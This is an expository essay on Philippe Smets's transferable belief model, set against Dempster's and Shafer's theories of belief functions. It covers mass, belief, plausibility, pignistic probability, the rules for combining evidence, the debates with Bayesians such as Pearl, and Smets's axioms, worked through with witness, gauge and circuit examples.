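# The transferable belief model: holding and revising belief without an underlying probability

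## The problem the model addresses and the terms it uses

The transferable belief model is a mathematical account of partial belief, that is, of how strongly someone believes that the answer to a question lies within a given set of possibilities. Philippe Smets (1938–2005), a Belgian who trained first in medicine and then in statistics, worked on it from the late 1970s until his death. It covers the same ground as the Bayesian approach, which represents an agent's opinion as a probability distribution over the possible answers. Smets's model also measures the strength of opinions but does not require those strengths to be probabilities. The agent, which may be a person, a robot or a piece of software, can divide one unit of belief among groups of answers as well as single answers, and it constructs a probability only when it has to act.

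*Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2000) illustrates the need for such a model with a murder case. There are three suspects, two men named Phil and Tom and a woman named Mary. A witness, whose testimony you give a reliability of 0.7, says the killer is a man. The testimony supports the pair Phil and Tom but gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

A probability distribution cannot assign belief to the pair "Phil or Tom" without dividing it between them. It gives each of the three suspects a number, the numbers sum to one, and the probability of the pair is Phil's number plus Tom's. Suppose that before the testimony you thought a man and a woman equally likely. If the witness is reliable with probability 0.7, the usual calculation gives "a man did it" a probability of 1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, where the second term covers the case in which the witness is unreliable.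 You must then divide the 0.85 between Phil and Tom, and most people would give each 0.425. Nothing in the testimony justifies that split over any other, and the distribution doesn't show whether Phil's 0.425 comes from ignorance or from a long investigation of him.

In the transferable belief model, you assign 0.7 to the pair {Phil, Tom} without dividing it between them. The other 0.3 goes to the whole set {Phil, Tom, Mary}, because a witness who is wrong or lying tells you nothing about the killer's sex. Your belief that a man did it is therefore 0.7, and your belief that a woman did it is 0. The 0 means only that you have no evidence that Mary did it, so she could still be the killer.

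The two analyses differ by 0.15. Smets calls the 0.7 the justified component of the probability and the 0.15 the random component. He leaves out the random component because it would matter only if some random process had picked the killer from a population that was half male, and none did. He adds that a court may not convict on the ground that most crimes are the work of some particular group. The courtroom is a favourable setting for this argument, though. Elsewhere base rates are good information, and Smets does not deny it. Smets (2013), in *Practical Uses of Belief Functions*, a 1999 conference paper that went online after his death, recommends using such data in the analysis whenever they exist. If all the data that a probability analysis needs are available, the model gives the probability answer. The dispute is about what to do when some of them are missing.

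### Frame, mass, belief and plausibility

The *frame*, written Ω, is the finite set of possible answers to the question. In the murder case, Ω = {Phil, Tom, Mary}. This frame has eight subsets, including the empty set and Ω itself. Each non-empty subset A stands for the statement that the true answer is in A.

The *mass* m(A) is the part of your belief that supports A and, for lack of information, supports no smaller set inside A. Every mass lies between 0 and 1, and together they use up the one unit of belief:

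Σ m(A) = 1, summed over all subsets A of Ω.

The whole division is a *basic belief assignment*. For the witness, m({Phil, Tom}) = 0.7, m(Ω) = 0.3, and every other subset gets zero. Glenn Shafer, the American statistician whose work Smets built on, called the same object a "basic probability assignment". In the main paper on the model, Smets and Kennes (1994) avoided the word "probability" wherever they could, to prevent confusion. Yager and Liu (2007) later reprinted the paper in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*.

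A mass is not yet a degree of belief. If you had some mass on Phil alone, it would support "Phil or Tom" too, since Phil is one of the two. The *belief* in A therefore adds up everything that supports A:

bel(A) = Σ m(B), summed over all non-empty subsets B of A.

*Plausibility* adds up everything that could come to support A if further information pointed that way:

pl(A) = Σ m(B), summed over all sets B that share at least one answer with A.

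Smets uses a second assignment, on the frame {a, b, c}, that illustrates the two quantities better than the witness example. It has m({a}) = 0.3, m({b, c}) = 0.5 and m({a, b, c}) = 0.2.

| Set | Mass | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| {b} | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| {c} | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| {a, b} | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| {a, c} | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| {b, c} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| {a, b, c} | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

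Take the row for {b}. Nothing supports b in particular, so its belief is 0. But the 0.5 on {b, c} and the 0.2 on the whole frame could both end up on b, and its plausibility is 0.7. The same row shows where the model leaves probability theory. Belief in b is 0, belief in c is 0, and belief in "b or c" is 0.5. For probabilities the last number would have to be the sum of the other two. Belief functions satisfy a weaker condition,

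bel(A ∪ B) ≥ bel(A) + bel(B) − bel(A ∩ B),

together with similar inequalities for three sets, four sets and so on. Taken alone these conditions are hard to interpret. The masses make sense of them: the surplus on the left is mass that supports the union without supporting either part.

Any one of mass, belief and plausibility determines the other two. For instance, m({b, c}) = bel({b, c}) − bel({b}) − bel({c}) = 0.5. The plausibility pl(A) is the belief in the whole frame minus the belief in the complement of A, so pl({a}) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A mass assignment can express more than a probability, but it needs more numbers. With three answers, a probability has two free numbers, because the third follows from the sum, while a mass assignment over the seven non-empty subsets has six.

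The formula for belief leaves out the empty set, the set with no answers in it. Shafer required m(∅) = 0, as in both assignments above. Smets allowed a positive mass there, in which case the belief in the whole frame is less than one. He excluded that mass from bel(A) because the empty set is a subset of both A and its complement, so the mass would count equally for both.

### Total ignorance and full probability

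*Vacuous belief* is one of the two extremes of opinion that the model can represent. It represents total ignorance by putting all the mass on the frame, m(Ω) = 1. Then bel(A) = 0 for every set A smaller than Ω, and pl(A) = 1 for every non-empty A. You are sure that the answer is in Ω and have no opinion beyond that.

Smets argues that ignorance must take this form. Three pieces of paper, labelled A, B and C, each have a proposition written on them. You know that exactly one proposition is true, but not what any of them says. By symmetry, you believe each to the same degree, α. You also have no reason to believe "A or B" more or less than C, so your belief in "A or B" is also α. Since A and B cannot both be true, the inequality for unions gives α ≥ α + α, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is α = 0. No probability can meet both requirements, because symmetry gives each proposition one third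 and "A or B" then gets two thirds.

The argument depends mainly on its second requirement. A Bayesian can answer that "A or B" covers two papers out of three, and that this is a reason to believe it more than C. Smets holds that the number of labels depends on how someone happened to write the propositions down, and is no evidence of which is true. If you share his view, no probability can express your ignorance, but a Bayesian can reject the argument at this step.

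At the other extreme, all the mass lies on single answers. Suppose m({a}) = 0.5, m({b}) = 0.3 and m({c}) = 0.2. The only masses inside {b, c} are those on b and c, so bel({b, c}) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. They are also the only masses that overlap {b, c}, so pl({b, c}) = 0.5 as well. Belief and plausibility are equal for every other set too, so bel is an ordinary probability distribution. A Bayesian's opinion is thus a basic belief assignment that puts no mass on a group of answers.

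Smets and Kennes reject the description of the transferable belief model as a generalised probability theory. Its formulas contain probability as a special case, but in their view this does not mean that an arbitrary assignment approximates some probability.

### Holding beliefs and acting on them

Smets separated two levels of opinion. At the *credal level* (from the Latin *credo*, I believe), which is always present, an agent holds and revises beliefs in the form of masses. At the *pignistic level* (from *pignus*, a bet), which appears only when a decision is due, the agent needs a probability to compare the expected gains of its options. It derives this *pignistic probability*, BetP, from the masses by dividing each mass equally among the members of its set. In the murder case, Phil gets 0.7/2 + 0.3/3 = 0.45, Tom gets the same, and Mary gets 0.1.

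The agent still ends up splitting probability equally between Phil and Tom, so a sceptic may wonder what the agent gained by postponing the split. In Smets's scheme, the agent uses the 0.45 only to choose among bets and keeps the 0.7 on the pair. When new evidence arrives, the agent revises the masses and computes a fresh probability from the result. A fair test of this distinction between belief and betting probability is whether it ever leads to different decisions from a Bayesian's. Smets and Kennes accept the test and concede that a separate credal level would be useless if the decisions were always the same.

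### What the model keeps and what it drops

The transferable belief model needs a set of possible answers, called the frame, because it divides belief by assigning masses to subsets of that set. The claim that no probability lies behind the beliefs means that Smets dropped a second space, which other theories place behind the frame.

That second space is the *interpretation space*: a set X of possible ways to read the evidence, with a probability P over them. In the murder case X would have two members, "the witness is reliable" with probability 0.7 and "the witness is unreliable" with probability 0.3. A rule then attaches to each reading the answers that it allows. The reliable reading allows Phil and Tom, and the unreliable one allows all three suspects. The probability of the readings that confine the killer to the pair is 0.7, the same number as bel({Phil, Tom}). The American statistician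 Arthur Dempster built his theory on this structure, and so did Jürg Kohlas and Paul-André Monney, who call the whole arrangement a *hint*. For them the probability over interpretations comes first and degrees of support follow from it. For Smets the masses on the frame come first. (The notation is a trap for anyone who reads both literatures. Kohlas and Monney write Ω for the interpretations and Θ for the answers, whereas here Ω is always the set of answers.)

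The transferable belief model does not require a probability on an interpretation space, though Smets and Kennes do not dispute that one may exist. The witness's reliability of 0.7 in the murder case, for example, looks very much like such a probability. In another of their examples, a chance process selects a translator from a group, with known probabilities. These probabilities explain where the masses come from but are not used after that.

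This difference has no practical effect until new information arrives. Someone who holds a probability over interpretations then has to consider whether the information changes it. For example, learning that one suspect has an alibi might make you trust the witness more or less. A user of Smets's model has no such probability to reconsider.

The transferable belief model also does without a probability over the answers themselves. Smets (2013), in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, a paper from around 1990 that also went online after his death, points out that Dempster's theory recognises such a probability, unknown but fixed within limits. In that theory, bel(A) and pl(A) are the bounds on the true probability of A. In the transferable belief model, {Phil, Tom} has a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 1, but these are not bounds on a hidden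 probability.

### A short chronology

Dempster's *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967) showed how a probability on one space yields upper and lower probabilities on another. Shafer turned this into a theory of belief in his book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), Shafer recalls that his idea was to assign some portions of belief to individual hypotheses and others only to groups of them, and to keep the word "probability" for objective chance. Smets's thesis, a model of medical diagnosis, followed in 1978. Smets says in *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, his annotated list of publications, that it contained the first version of Bayes' theorem for belief functions. Jeff Barnett, who worked on methods of computing with belief functions, introduced the label "Dempster-Shafer" in 1981.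 Smets came to think the label misleading because it covered several theories in which the numbers mean different things, and in 1988 he named his own theory the transferable belief model. The main paper, with Robert Kennes, appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1994. Kohlas and Monney published their book on hints, which keeps the interpretation space, a year later.

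## What Dempster and Shafer assumed

Smets took most of his mathematics from Dempster and Shafer. Dempster began with a probability, but Shafer's 1976 book began with the degrees of belief themselves. Smets followed the book and objected when Shafer later brought probability back.

### Dempster's construction

Dempster's problem came from R. A. Fisher's fiducial argument, a statistical method for getting probabilities for an unknown quantity from data without the prior distribution that a Bayesian needs. Most statisticians preferred other methods. According to Shafer, Fisher suggested in 1957 that for data such as counts the conclusion might have to be an interval instead of a single probability, and Dempster worked this idea out in the late 1960s.

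Dempster's 1967 paper, which Yager and Liu reprint in full, gives the general construction. It starts from the interpretation space introduced earlier, a set X of possible circumstances with a probability P over them, and a rule Γ that assigns to each circumstance x the set Γ(x) of answers that remain possible if x holds. Dempster calls Γ a multivalued mapping because it can assign several answers to one x. If Γ assigned exactly one answer to each x, P would carry over to an ordinary probability on Ω.

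For example, the pressure in a boiler may be low, normal or high, and the boiler's gauge has one lamp. If the gauge is sound, the lamp lights only when the pressure is normal or high. If it is unsound, the lamp gives no information about the pressure. The gauge is sound with probability 0.8, and the lamp is lit.

Here the rule gives Γ(sound) = {normal, high} and Γ(unsound) = {low, normal, high}. The *lower probability* of a set A adds up the probability of every circumstance that guarantees an answer in A, and the *upper probability* adds up the probability of every circumstance that allows one:

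P₍lower₎(A) = P({x : Γ(x) is non-empty and lies inside A}),

P₍upper₎(A) = P({x : Γ(x) overlaps A}).

Only soundness guarantees "normal or high", so that set has a lower probability of 0.8. Both circumstances allow it, so its upper probability is 1. The lower and upper probabilities of "low" are 0 and 0.2. Those of "high" alone are 0 and 1, because the lamp can't distinguish high from normal. The lower and upper probabilities are the belief and plausibility of the previous section, and the masses are the probabilities of the two circumstances.

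Dempster's calculation assumes that your probability that the gauge is sound is still 0.8 after you look at the lamp. If you thought that the pressure was nearly always low, a lit lamp would make you suspect the gauge. The calculation leaves out that suspicion because it contains no prior opinion about the pressure. Shafer describes keeping the 0.8 as continuing to believe the probabilities, and he traces this step to Fisher.

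The formulas above also omit a division. Dempster divides both numbers by the total probability of the circumstances that allow at least one answer. This probability is 1 with one gauge but may be less with two. Suppose a second gauge, sound with probability 0.5, has a lamp that lights only when the pressure is low, and this lamp is also lit. Dempster pairs each circumstance of one gauge with each circumstance of the other, multiplies their probabilities and keeps the answers that both allow.

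| First gauge | Second gauge | Probability | Answers allowed | After division by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | sound | 0.4 | none | removed |
| sound | unsound | 0.4 | normal, high | 0.667 |
| unsound | sound | 0.1 | low | 0.167 |
| unsound | unsound | 0.1 | low, normal, high | 0.167 |

The two gauges cannot both be sound, because no pressure is consistent with both readings. Dempster removes the pair in which both are sound and rescales the probabilities of the other three. Later writers call this calculation Dempster's rule. In his setting the rescaling is ordinary conditional probability, since you have learned something about the gauges, and the probability that the first one is sound falls from 0.8 to 0.667. Without a set X whose probabilities can be conditioned, the rescaling needs some other justification.

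Multiplying the probabilities requires the two sources to be independent. Dempster admits that independence is harder to describe in real-world terms than to define mathematically. He would often count measurements by different observers on different equipment as independent, but not the opinions of people with overlapping experience.

Dempster also worked out which ordinary probabilities on the answers fit between the bounds. You get all of them by dividing the probability of each circumstance among the answers it allows. For the first gauge, you split the 0.8 between normal and high in any way you like, and the 0.2 among all three. But some sensible bounds don't come from any mapping. For example, if you know only that none of three answers has a probability above one half, each single answer has a lower probability of 0 and each pair has one of 0.5. Each of the three pairs would then need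 a mass of 0.5, and since masses must sum to 1, the whole frame would need −0.5. No circumstance can have a negative probability, so no mapping gives these bounds. Belief functions are therefore a special kind of lower probability, and the bounds someone can state on a probability may not be of this kind.

### Shafer's book

Shafer read Dempster's papers as a doctoral student in 1971. He was less interested in the statistical methods than in the calculus they used, and he wondered why people should not use it for beliefs based on ordinary, non-statistical evidence.

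Shafer's book defines a belief function only by conditions on its values, without reference to X, P or Γ. A function bel on the subsets of the frame Ω is a belief function if bel(∅) = 0, bel(Ω) = 1, and it satisfies the inequalities for unions described in the previous section, for any number of sets. Shafer proved that a function meets these conditions exactly when it comes from masses that sum to one with m(∅) = 0.

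Dempster had derived his rule from the independence of two probabilities. Shafer kept the rule, but his book, as Yager and Liu point out in their introduction, presents it as a definition of how to combine distinct bodies of evidence. The arithmetic is the same, including the removal of the impossible combinations and the rescaling.

The simplest belief function in the book gives a degree of support p to one proposition and leaves the remaining 1 − p on the whole frame. The gauge with its 0.8 is an example. Shafer found the same idea in the work of George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop who calculated the credibility of witnesses. If two independent witnesses with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 report the same event, the chance that neither is reliable is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the event gets a support of 0.9. Dempster's rule gives the same result. Shafer then defined the *weight of evidence*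 as −log(1 − p), which turns the multiplication into addition. The witnesses' weights are about 1.61 and 0.69, which add up to 2.30, the weight for a support of 0.9. He wrote the book to explain a conjecture about such weights, but few readers noticed the conjecture, and the book became famous for its introductory chapters.

Shafer's dissertation had already shown that a mapping from a probability can represent any belief function, so you can construct an X even when the definition omits it. On a finite frame, let X be the list of sets that carry mass, let the probability of each be its mass, and let Γ send each set to itself. This works for any basic belief assignment, whatever the evidence was, so you cannot tell from the formulas whether a probability underlies someone's beliefs. That depends on whether the X you have written down describes anything.

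### Coded messages and random sets

The book left open what a number such as 0.8 means when there is no gauge with a known failure rate. In 1978–79 the psychologists David Krantz and Amos Tversky, who worked on the theory of measurement, pressed Shafer on this. They asked what scale he was using, if he was measuring the strength of evidence.

Bayesians explain a degree of belief by comparing the evidence with a device whose chances are known. You say "0.8" when you are as confident as someone who expects to draw a red ball from an urn in which eight of the ten balls are red. Shafer's 1981 version replaces the urn with a coded message. Somebody picks a code at random from a list, and you know the list and the chance of each code. You see the message but not which code was used. Suppose there are ten equally likely codes. With eight of them, the message reads "the pressure is normal or high",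 and with the other two it reads "the pressure is low, normal or high". You still believe the codes are equally likely after seeing the message, so you commit 0.8 to the first reading and 0.2 to the second. In general, if code i has probability pᵢ and gives the message the meaning Aᵢ, then pᵢ becomes mass on Aᵢ.

The coded message serves as a standard of comparison, and real evidence need not arrive in code. You assign 0.8 when you judge your evidence to be about as strong as that message. A related picture treats the mass function as the distribution of a *random set*, so that m(A) is the probability that a randomly chosen set is A. Hung Nguyen, a mathematician working with Lotfi Zadeh, made that connection in the 1970s.

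Smets objected to this development. In his reading, Shafer's book models beliefs without considering probability theory, and the later papers created confusion by using random sets, one-to-many mappings, and upper and lower probabilities. He offered the transferable belief model as a justification of the book's approach. Around 1990 he described it as a "purified" form of the Dempster-Shafer model, with every connection to probability deleted.

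Shafer's own recollections bear out part of the complaint. He says that he had meant to give belief functions an interpretation and a mathematics independent of probability theory, and that Krantz told him that by using coded messages he had moved back towards Dempster. Shafer agreed, and lost interest in an old paper that carried out the earlier programme. His position did change, then, but whether the change caused confusion or removed some is a separate question. Coded messages fix the meaning of the numbers by reference to chance, though they don't commit anyone to a hidden random process behind each piece of evidence. A reader who, like Smets, wants degrees of belief to have a meaning that doesn't depend on chance will still object.

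### One name for several theories

The label "Dempster-Shafer" caught on quickly in artificial intelligence, where many people read Shafer's book without knowing what he and others had written about it since. Smets thought no model deserved the name. People applied it to at least five interpretations of the same formulas, and for the gauge all five give 0.8 to "normal or high".

In a theory of lower probabilities, the statement has some probability, which you know only to be at least 0.8. In Dempster's model and in the theory of hints, 0.8 is the probability of the circumstances that guarantee the statement. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Enrique Ruspini proposed reading 0.8 as the probability that you can prove the statement, or know it, rather than the probability that it is true. In Smets's own model, 0.8 is the strength of your justified opinion, with no underlying probability.

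The difference in meaning matters because the calculations stop agreeing when you learn something new. Suppose you have only the first gauge, and someone tells you that the pressure is not high. Dempster intersects this with the gauge's reading. If the gauge is sound, the pressure must now be normal, so "normal" gets a lower probability of 0.8. Smets moves the mass in the same way and gets the same number. If you instead believe in a true but unknown probability distribution, you must condition every candidate distribution on the new information. One candidate puts 0.2 on low, nothing on normal and 0.8 on high. Once you rule out high, that candidate makes low certain. Another candidate puts everything on normal. Your bounds for "normal" are now 0 and 1, the same as if you had no gauge.

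Dempster's 1967 paper defines both procedures and proves that his own bounds always lie within the other procedure's. Smets complained that some writers noticed only that the two theories agree before new information arrives, and so mixed them, treating belief and plausibility as limits on an unknown probability and then revising them by Dempster's rule. He traced most of the errors in the literature to uncritical use of Dempster's rules of conditioning and combination. The gauge example supports him, because a person who believes in a true probability and still reports 0.8 has excluded the first candidate without any reason.

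### What Dempster and Shafer said later

Smets took Dempster to accept an unknown probability over the answers. Dempster (2007) denies this in *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*. He regrets that his old terms, upper and lower probability, led people to debate whether a true probability lies between the bounds, and writes that "true probabilities nowhere appear in the theory". His choice of conditioning in 1967 fits this denial, since he knew of the other procedure and preferred his own.

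Neither Dempster nor Smets puts a probability on the answers, but they disagree about the masses. For Dempster, the mass function is an ordinary probability distribution over non-empty subsets of the frame instead of single answers. He now attaches three numbers to each statement, a probability p for it, a probability q against it, and a probability r of "don't know", with p + q + r = 1. With the first gauge, "normal or high" gets (0.8, 0, 0.2) and "high" gets (0, 0, 1). Dempster thinks "don't know" is present even in a Bayesian analysis, where r is zero for every statement, because any such analysis leaves out features of the world about which the analyst has assumed nothing.

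In their foreword to Yager and Liu's collection, Dempster and Shafer wrote that some authors, including their "departed friend" Smets, had tried to distance the theory from probability, whereas they had long believed that it is "best regarded as a way of using probability". They also conceded that people were still asking the questions of the 1980s, such as how to tell whether bodies of evidence are independent. In work from 2011, Shafer tried to explain what it means to go on believing a probability. On his account, you judge that an opponent who bets at the odds in question, using any simple strategy, will not multiply the money at risk by a large factor.

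The reading that all three men rejected has survived. Cuzzolin (2018), in *Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory*, a book on belief functions in computer vision, introduces Shafer's theory as a way to express partial belief through lower and upper bounds on probabilities. A few lines later he calls it "rather controversial" to see a belief function as a set of probabilities. He declines to argue for one correct approach and treats theories of uncertainty as tools for different problems. This is reasonable as long as users notice that choosing a theory also means choosing a rule for revising beliefs.

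### What Smets's model takes from the classical theory

A user of the transferable belief model will recognise nearly everything in Shafer's book. The frame, the masses on sets of answers and the sums that give belief and plausibility are the same. The core of combination is also the same, multiplying masses and intersecting sets.

Smets allows mass on the empty set, so rescaling is unnecessary. For the two gauges that disagree, a user of his model can stop at the column of probabilities in the table above and leave 0.4 on the empty set as a record of the contradiction. Dempster's approach is closer to this than the dispute over normalisation suggests. Dempster also recommends working with unrescaled masses, and calls the 0.4 *conflict*, but he rescales at the end, when he interprets the result as someone's uncertainty.

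The rules also needed a new defence, because Smets could not appeal to a product of probabilities and didn't want to adopt the rules by definition. He derived them from requirements on how mass may move, for example that two pieces of evidence should give the same result in either order.

Dempster can use X and P to define independence: the probability of a pair of circumstances is the product of their separate probabilities. Without the interpretation space, there is only the idea that two pieces of evidence are distinct, which Smets himself calls an ill-defined concept. Shafer's book has the same problem. He defends himself by arguing that Bayesian conditioning rests on a similar intuitive judgement, which the mathematics cannot make.

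Shafer's book deals only with judging evidence, so Smets had little to build on for decisions. In 1982 Shafer drafted a method for choosing between actions, on the principle that a person's goals, like their beliefs, have only limited detail, but he did not publish the paper until 2016. By then Smets had long since developed his own way of getting from belief to action, the pignistic probability.

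## The case for belief with no probability behind it

Dempster and Shafer both came to describe belief functions as a way of using probability. Smets never did, and his reasons amount to three premises:

1. A degree of belief should measure only the support that your evidence gives to a statement.
2. If you have no evidence about a question, your beliefs should reflect that, and no single probability distribution can do so.
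3. If you assume that a probability exists over the answers, you already claim to know something, and you may not know it.

Someone who accepts all three still needs a reason to choose belief functions over other measures that break the addition rule of probability. Smets tried to give that reason with a set of axioms, which he published in several versions from 1993 on.

### Support without a random draw

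In the murder case, Smets assigns a belief of 0.7 that the killer is a man, while the probability analysis gives 0.85. The size of the gap depends on the prior probability that the killer is a man, which the analysis sets at one half. For a prior of x, the probability is 0.7 + 0.3x, which is 0.97 if nine killers in ten are men and 0.73 if one in ten is. The testimony is the same in both cases and accounts only for the 0.7.

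Smets holds that x does not exist without a random draw. He therefore rejects the interpretation of 0.7 as the lowest probability that the testimony allows. That interpretation treats x as a real but unknown quantity between 0 and 1, which would put the probability between 0.7 and 1.

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), Shafer gives an example in which a woman named Betty tells him that a tree fell on his car. In his experience, witnesses like her have been reliable 90% of the time, so he gives her statement a belief of 0.9. None of those earlier witnesses ever told him that a tree had fallen on his car, so he has a frequency for the reliability of witnesses but none for the event itself. He thinks belief functions are useful in just this situation.

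The Swedish jurist Per Olof Ekelöf proposed a similar idea in law. His theory of "evidentiary value" separates the thing to prove, the facts offered as evidence, and the mechanism by which the thing to prove causes those facts. According to Smets, the theory's supporters think a court should care more about the probability that the mechanism worked than about the probability of the thing to prove. In the murder case, the first of these is the probability that the witness said "a man" because the killer was a man, which is 0.7.

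The objection is that people usually want to know what is true, and care about support only as a means to that. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, uses the example of diagnosing a faulty circuit. A repairer normally wants to know how probable it is that a component is faulty. The belief in a fault is instead the probability that the evidence leaves no other explanation. Pearl expects anyone who acts on that belief to make poor decisions about testing and replacement.

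Smets would not act on it either, since his agent converts its masses into a pignistic probability before making any decision. Pearl's repairer example therefore doesn't refute the premise, but it reduces the premise to the weaker claim that support is worth recording separately. That record is justified only if it helps when new evidence arrives. A careful Bayesian can keep a record too, by including the witness's reliability in the model as a variable instead of storing only the 0.85.

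### Ignorance and the number of labels

Smets argues for the second premise with the case of the three sealed papers. He requires equal belief in A, in C and in "A or B", and so arrives at the vacuous belief.

A Bayesian who rejects the requirement faces a problem when you learn that C's proposition is two propositions, C₁ and C₂, which cannot both be true. Symmetry gave A a probability of one third with three labels, but gives it one quarter with four. The Bayesian can avoid the change by fixing the probabilities on one list of answers and carrying them over to any finer list. This is consistent, but the probabilities then depend on which list came first, although you had no evidence in favour of either.

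The argument gives weaker support to Smets's own model. You can also satisfy his equalities by representing ignorance as the set of all probability distributions on the three papers, because the lowest probability in that set is 0 for A, for C and for "A or B". Smets separately assumes that you can always compare your beliefs in any two sets of answers, which leads to a single number for each set. He admits that this assumption is "not so innocuous", because it rules out theories that use sets of probabilities, such as that of the American philosopher Henry Kyburg. The example of the sealed papers gives no reason to accept it.

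### Is the existence of a probability information?

The third premise, as Smets states it, is that claiming that a probability distribution exists on the space of answers "is in itself already an information". He says that anyone who accepts that one exists should use upper and lower probabilities instead of his model.

Smets needed this premise to answer the American philosopher Isaac Levi, who in 1983 criticized the way Dempster revises beliefs. Dempster keeps the probabilities of the interpretations fixed when he learns something about the answers. Levi objected that anyone who has probabilities for both must explain why learning about the answers leaves the probabilities of the interpretations unchanged. Smets concedes that Levi is right about anyone who assumes probabilities on all the relevant spaces, but he doesn't assume them. Where a probability is available, he lets it constrain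 the beliefs, but he doesn't infer that another probability exists on a space about which he has no information.

Shafer supports him here on different grounds. Shafer thinks people construct probabilities by comparing their evidence with games of chance, and that sometimes the comparison isn't convincing. He complains that Pearl keeps asking for "the probability that A is true given the evidence" without considering that this probability may not exist.

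In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* (1992), Pearl answers that failing to measure an object's mass doesn't make us doubt that it has one. He says we impose probability on the world, as we do mass, because it helps us think and calculate, and filling in a missing probability doesn't commit us to a random process. On this view, you can set x to one half in the murder case without believing that anyone drew the killer from a population.

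Pearl is right that a Bayesian who fills in a missing probability makes no claim about how the true answer came about. But the probability does constrain later opinions, as the next example shows, and to that extent Smets is right that it is not neutral.

### The axioms

In *Quantifying Beliefs by Belief Functions* (1993), Smets starts from an unspecified function that gives each set of answers a degree of belief between 0 and 1. He then sets out requirements for an ideal agent's degrees of belief and shows that only belief functions meet them. An unpublished 1995 report contains the full proofs. Smets (1997) presents a shorter version with some differences, and says that the proposal to replace probability functions with belief functions had until then lacked a justification.

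One requirement is that two descriptions get the same degree of belief if, given everything you know, they describe the same proposition. Others concern changes to the frame. You *refine* a frame when you split an answer into several more detailed ones, and *coarsen* it when you merge answers. If the change brings no information, your beliefs in the old statements should stay the same. Another requirement covers learning that some answers are impossible.

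A later example by Smets illustrates these requirements. A piece of equipment has failed because exactly one of its circuits is broken. Factory A makes good circuits and factory B makes poor ones, so you think the broken circuit probably came from B, with a belief of, say, 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. You then learn that A's circuits are green and B's are white or pink. As far as you know, colour has nothing to do with failure. This refines the frame from {A, B} to {green, white, pink}, and your belief remains 0.4 for "green" and 0.6 for "white or pink".

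Next, a reliable sensor, which can detect only pink, reports that the broken circuit is not pink. This means the circuit is white if and only if B made it. Smets holds that the report gives you no reason to change your belief about which factory made the circuit, so your belief should be 0.4 for green and 0.6 for white.

A Bayesian agrees with the refinement but can't accept this result, because the Bayesian has to divide the 0.6 between white and pink. If the division is even, the report raises the probability of green from 0.4 to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Green stays at 0.4 only if pink had a probability of 0. But if the sensor were one that detects white instead, and it reported "not white", the same reasoning would require white to have had a probability of 0. Both cannot be 0, since together they have 0.6. In the transferable belief model, the mass of 0.6 lies on the pair {white, pink}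 and moves as a whole to whichever colour remains, so green keeps 0.4 in both cases.

In the 1993 paper, Smets points out that probability theory satisfies nearly all of his axioms. The only exception is that it does not satisfy both homomorphism and preservation at once. These terms come from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's work on belief change. *Preservation* means that if you are certain of something, you stay certain of it after learning anything compatible with it. *Homomorphism* means that revising a mixture of two opinions gives the same mixture of the revised opinions.

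The circuits show how Bayesian conditioning breaks homomorphism. Mixing the opinion "certainly green", with weight 0.4, and the opinion "white or pink, evenly", with weight 0.6, gives 0.4 for green, 0.3 for white and 0.3 for pink. If you rule out pink in each opinion before mixing, the first stays at green and the second becomes white, so the mixture is 0.4 green and 0.6 white. If you mix first and then rule out pink, green gets 0.57.

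A Bayesian would reject this requirement, with good reason. The report "not pink" rules out one way the broken circuit could have come from B and no way it could have come from A, so it favours A unless you were sure that a broken B-circuit would be white. Smets answers that this reasoning suits a circuit that someone picked at random, whereas here a particular circuit is broken and you are finding out which. He accepts the Bayesian result once there is a random element to take into account. But the Bayesian can reply that colour is irrelevant to failure by assumption, so if you also knew that 30% of B's circuits were pink, a broken B-circuit would have a 30% chance of being pink and the report would count against B. They disagree only when you know nothing about the share of pink circuits.

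Smets remarks that rejecting his axioms might mean rejecting probability theory too, since probability theory satisfies most of them. This argument is weak, because a Bayesian can keep all the shared axioms and reject the combination of the two properties on which the theories differ.

The requirements so far do not yet single out belief functions. The inequality for unions given earlier, for two sets, has a counterpart for any number of sets. For three it reads

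bel(A ∪ B ∪ C) ≥ bel(A) + bel(B) + bel(C) − bel(A ∩ B) − bel(A ∩ C) − bel(B ∩ C) + bel(A ∩ B ∩ C).

Belief functions satisfy all of these, which is equivalent to having no negative masses. Smets gets them from his *closure axiom*, which requires that you can derive any measure of belief from measures on less specific frames. Refinement and conditioning only move mass from one set to another, so they never turn a positive mass into a negative one.

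They do leave a choice about how much belief each new answer receives. After the refinement in the example, "white" could get the minimum, 0, or the maximum, 0.6. Smets shows that, given the closure axiom, functions that always take the minimum are belief functions and those that always take the maximum are plausibility functions.

The closure axiom has little to do with the disagreement between Smets and the Bayesians, because every probability distribution is already a belief function. It is aimed at people who work with lower probabilities. The earlier opinion that none of three answers has a probability above one half gives each single answer a lower probability of 0, each pair 0.5, and the whole frame 1. These values satisfy the inequality for two sets, but the inequality for three sets, applied to the three pairs, requires 1 ≥ 1.5. The axiom therefore forbids an opinion that many people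 would call reasonable.

Smets (2003) argues for the same conclusion without the closure axiom. He assumes that a measure of belief must satisfy the inequality for two sets, and adds other rationality requirements. One of them uses the negation of a belief function, an idea from the French researchers Didier Dubois and Henri Prade. Negating an assignment of masses means supposing that its source always lies, so each mass moves from its set to the complement. He then shows that if a matrix multiplication can represent every revision of belief, no mass can be negative.

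Negative masses cause trouble when we negate the opinion about the three answers. That opinion has mass 0.5 on each pair and −0.5 on the whole frame. After negation, each single answer has mass 0.5 and the empty set has −0.5. The belief in the whole frame is then 1.5, which makes no sense as a degree of belief.

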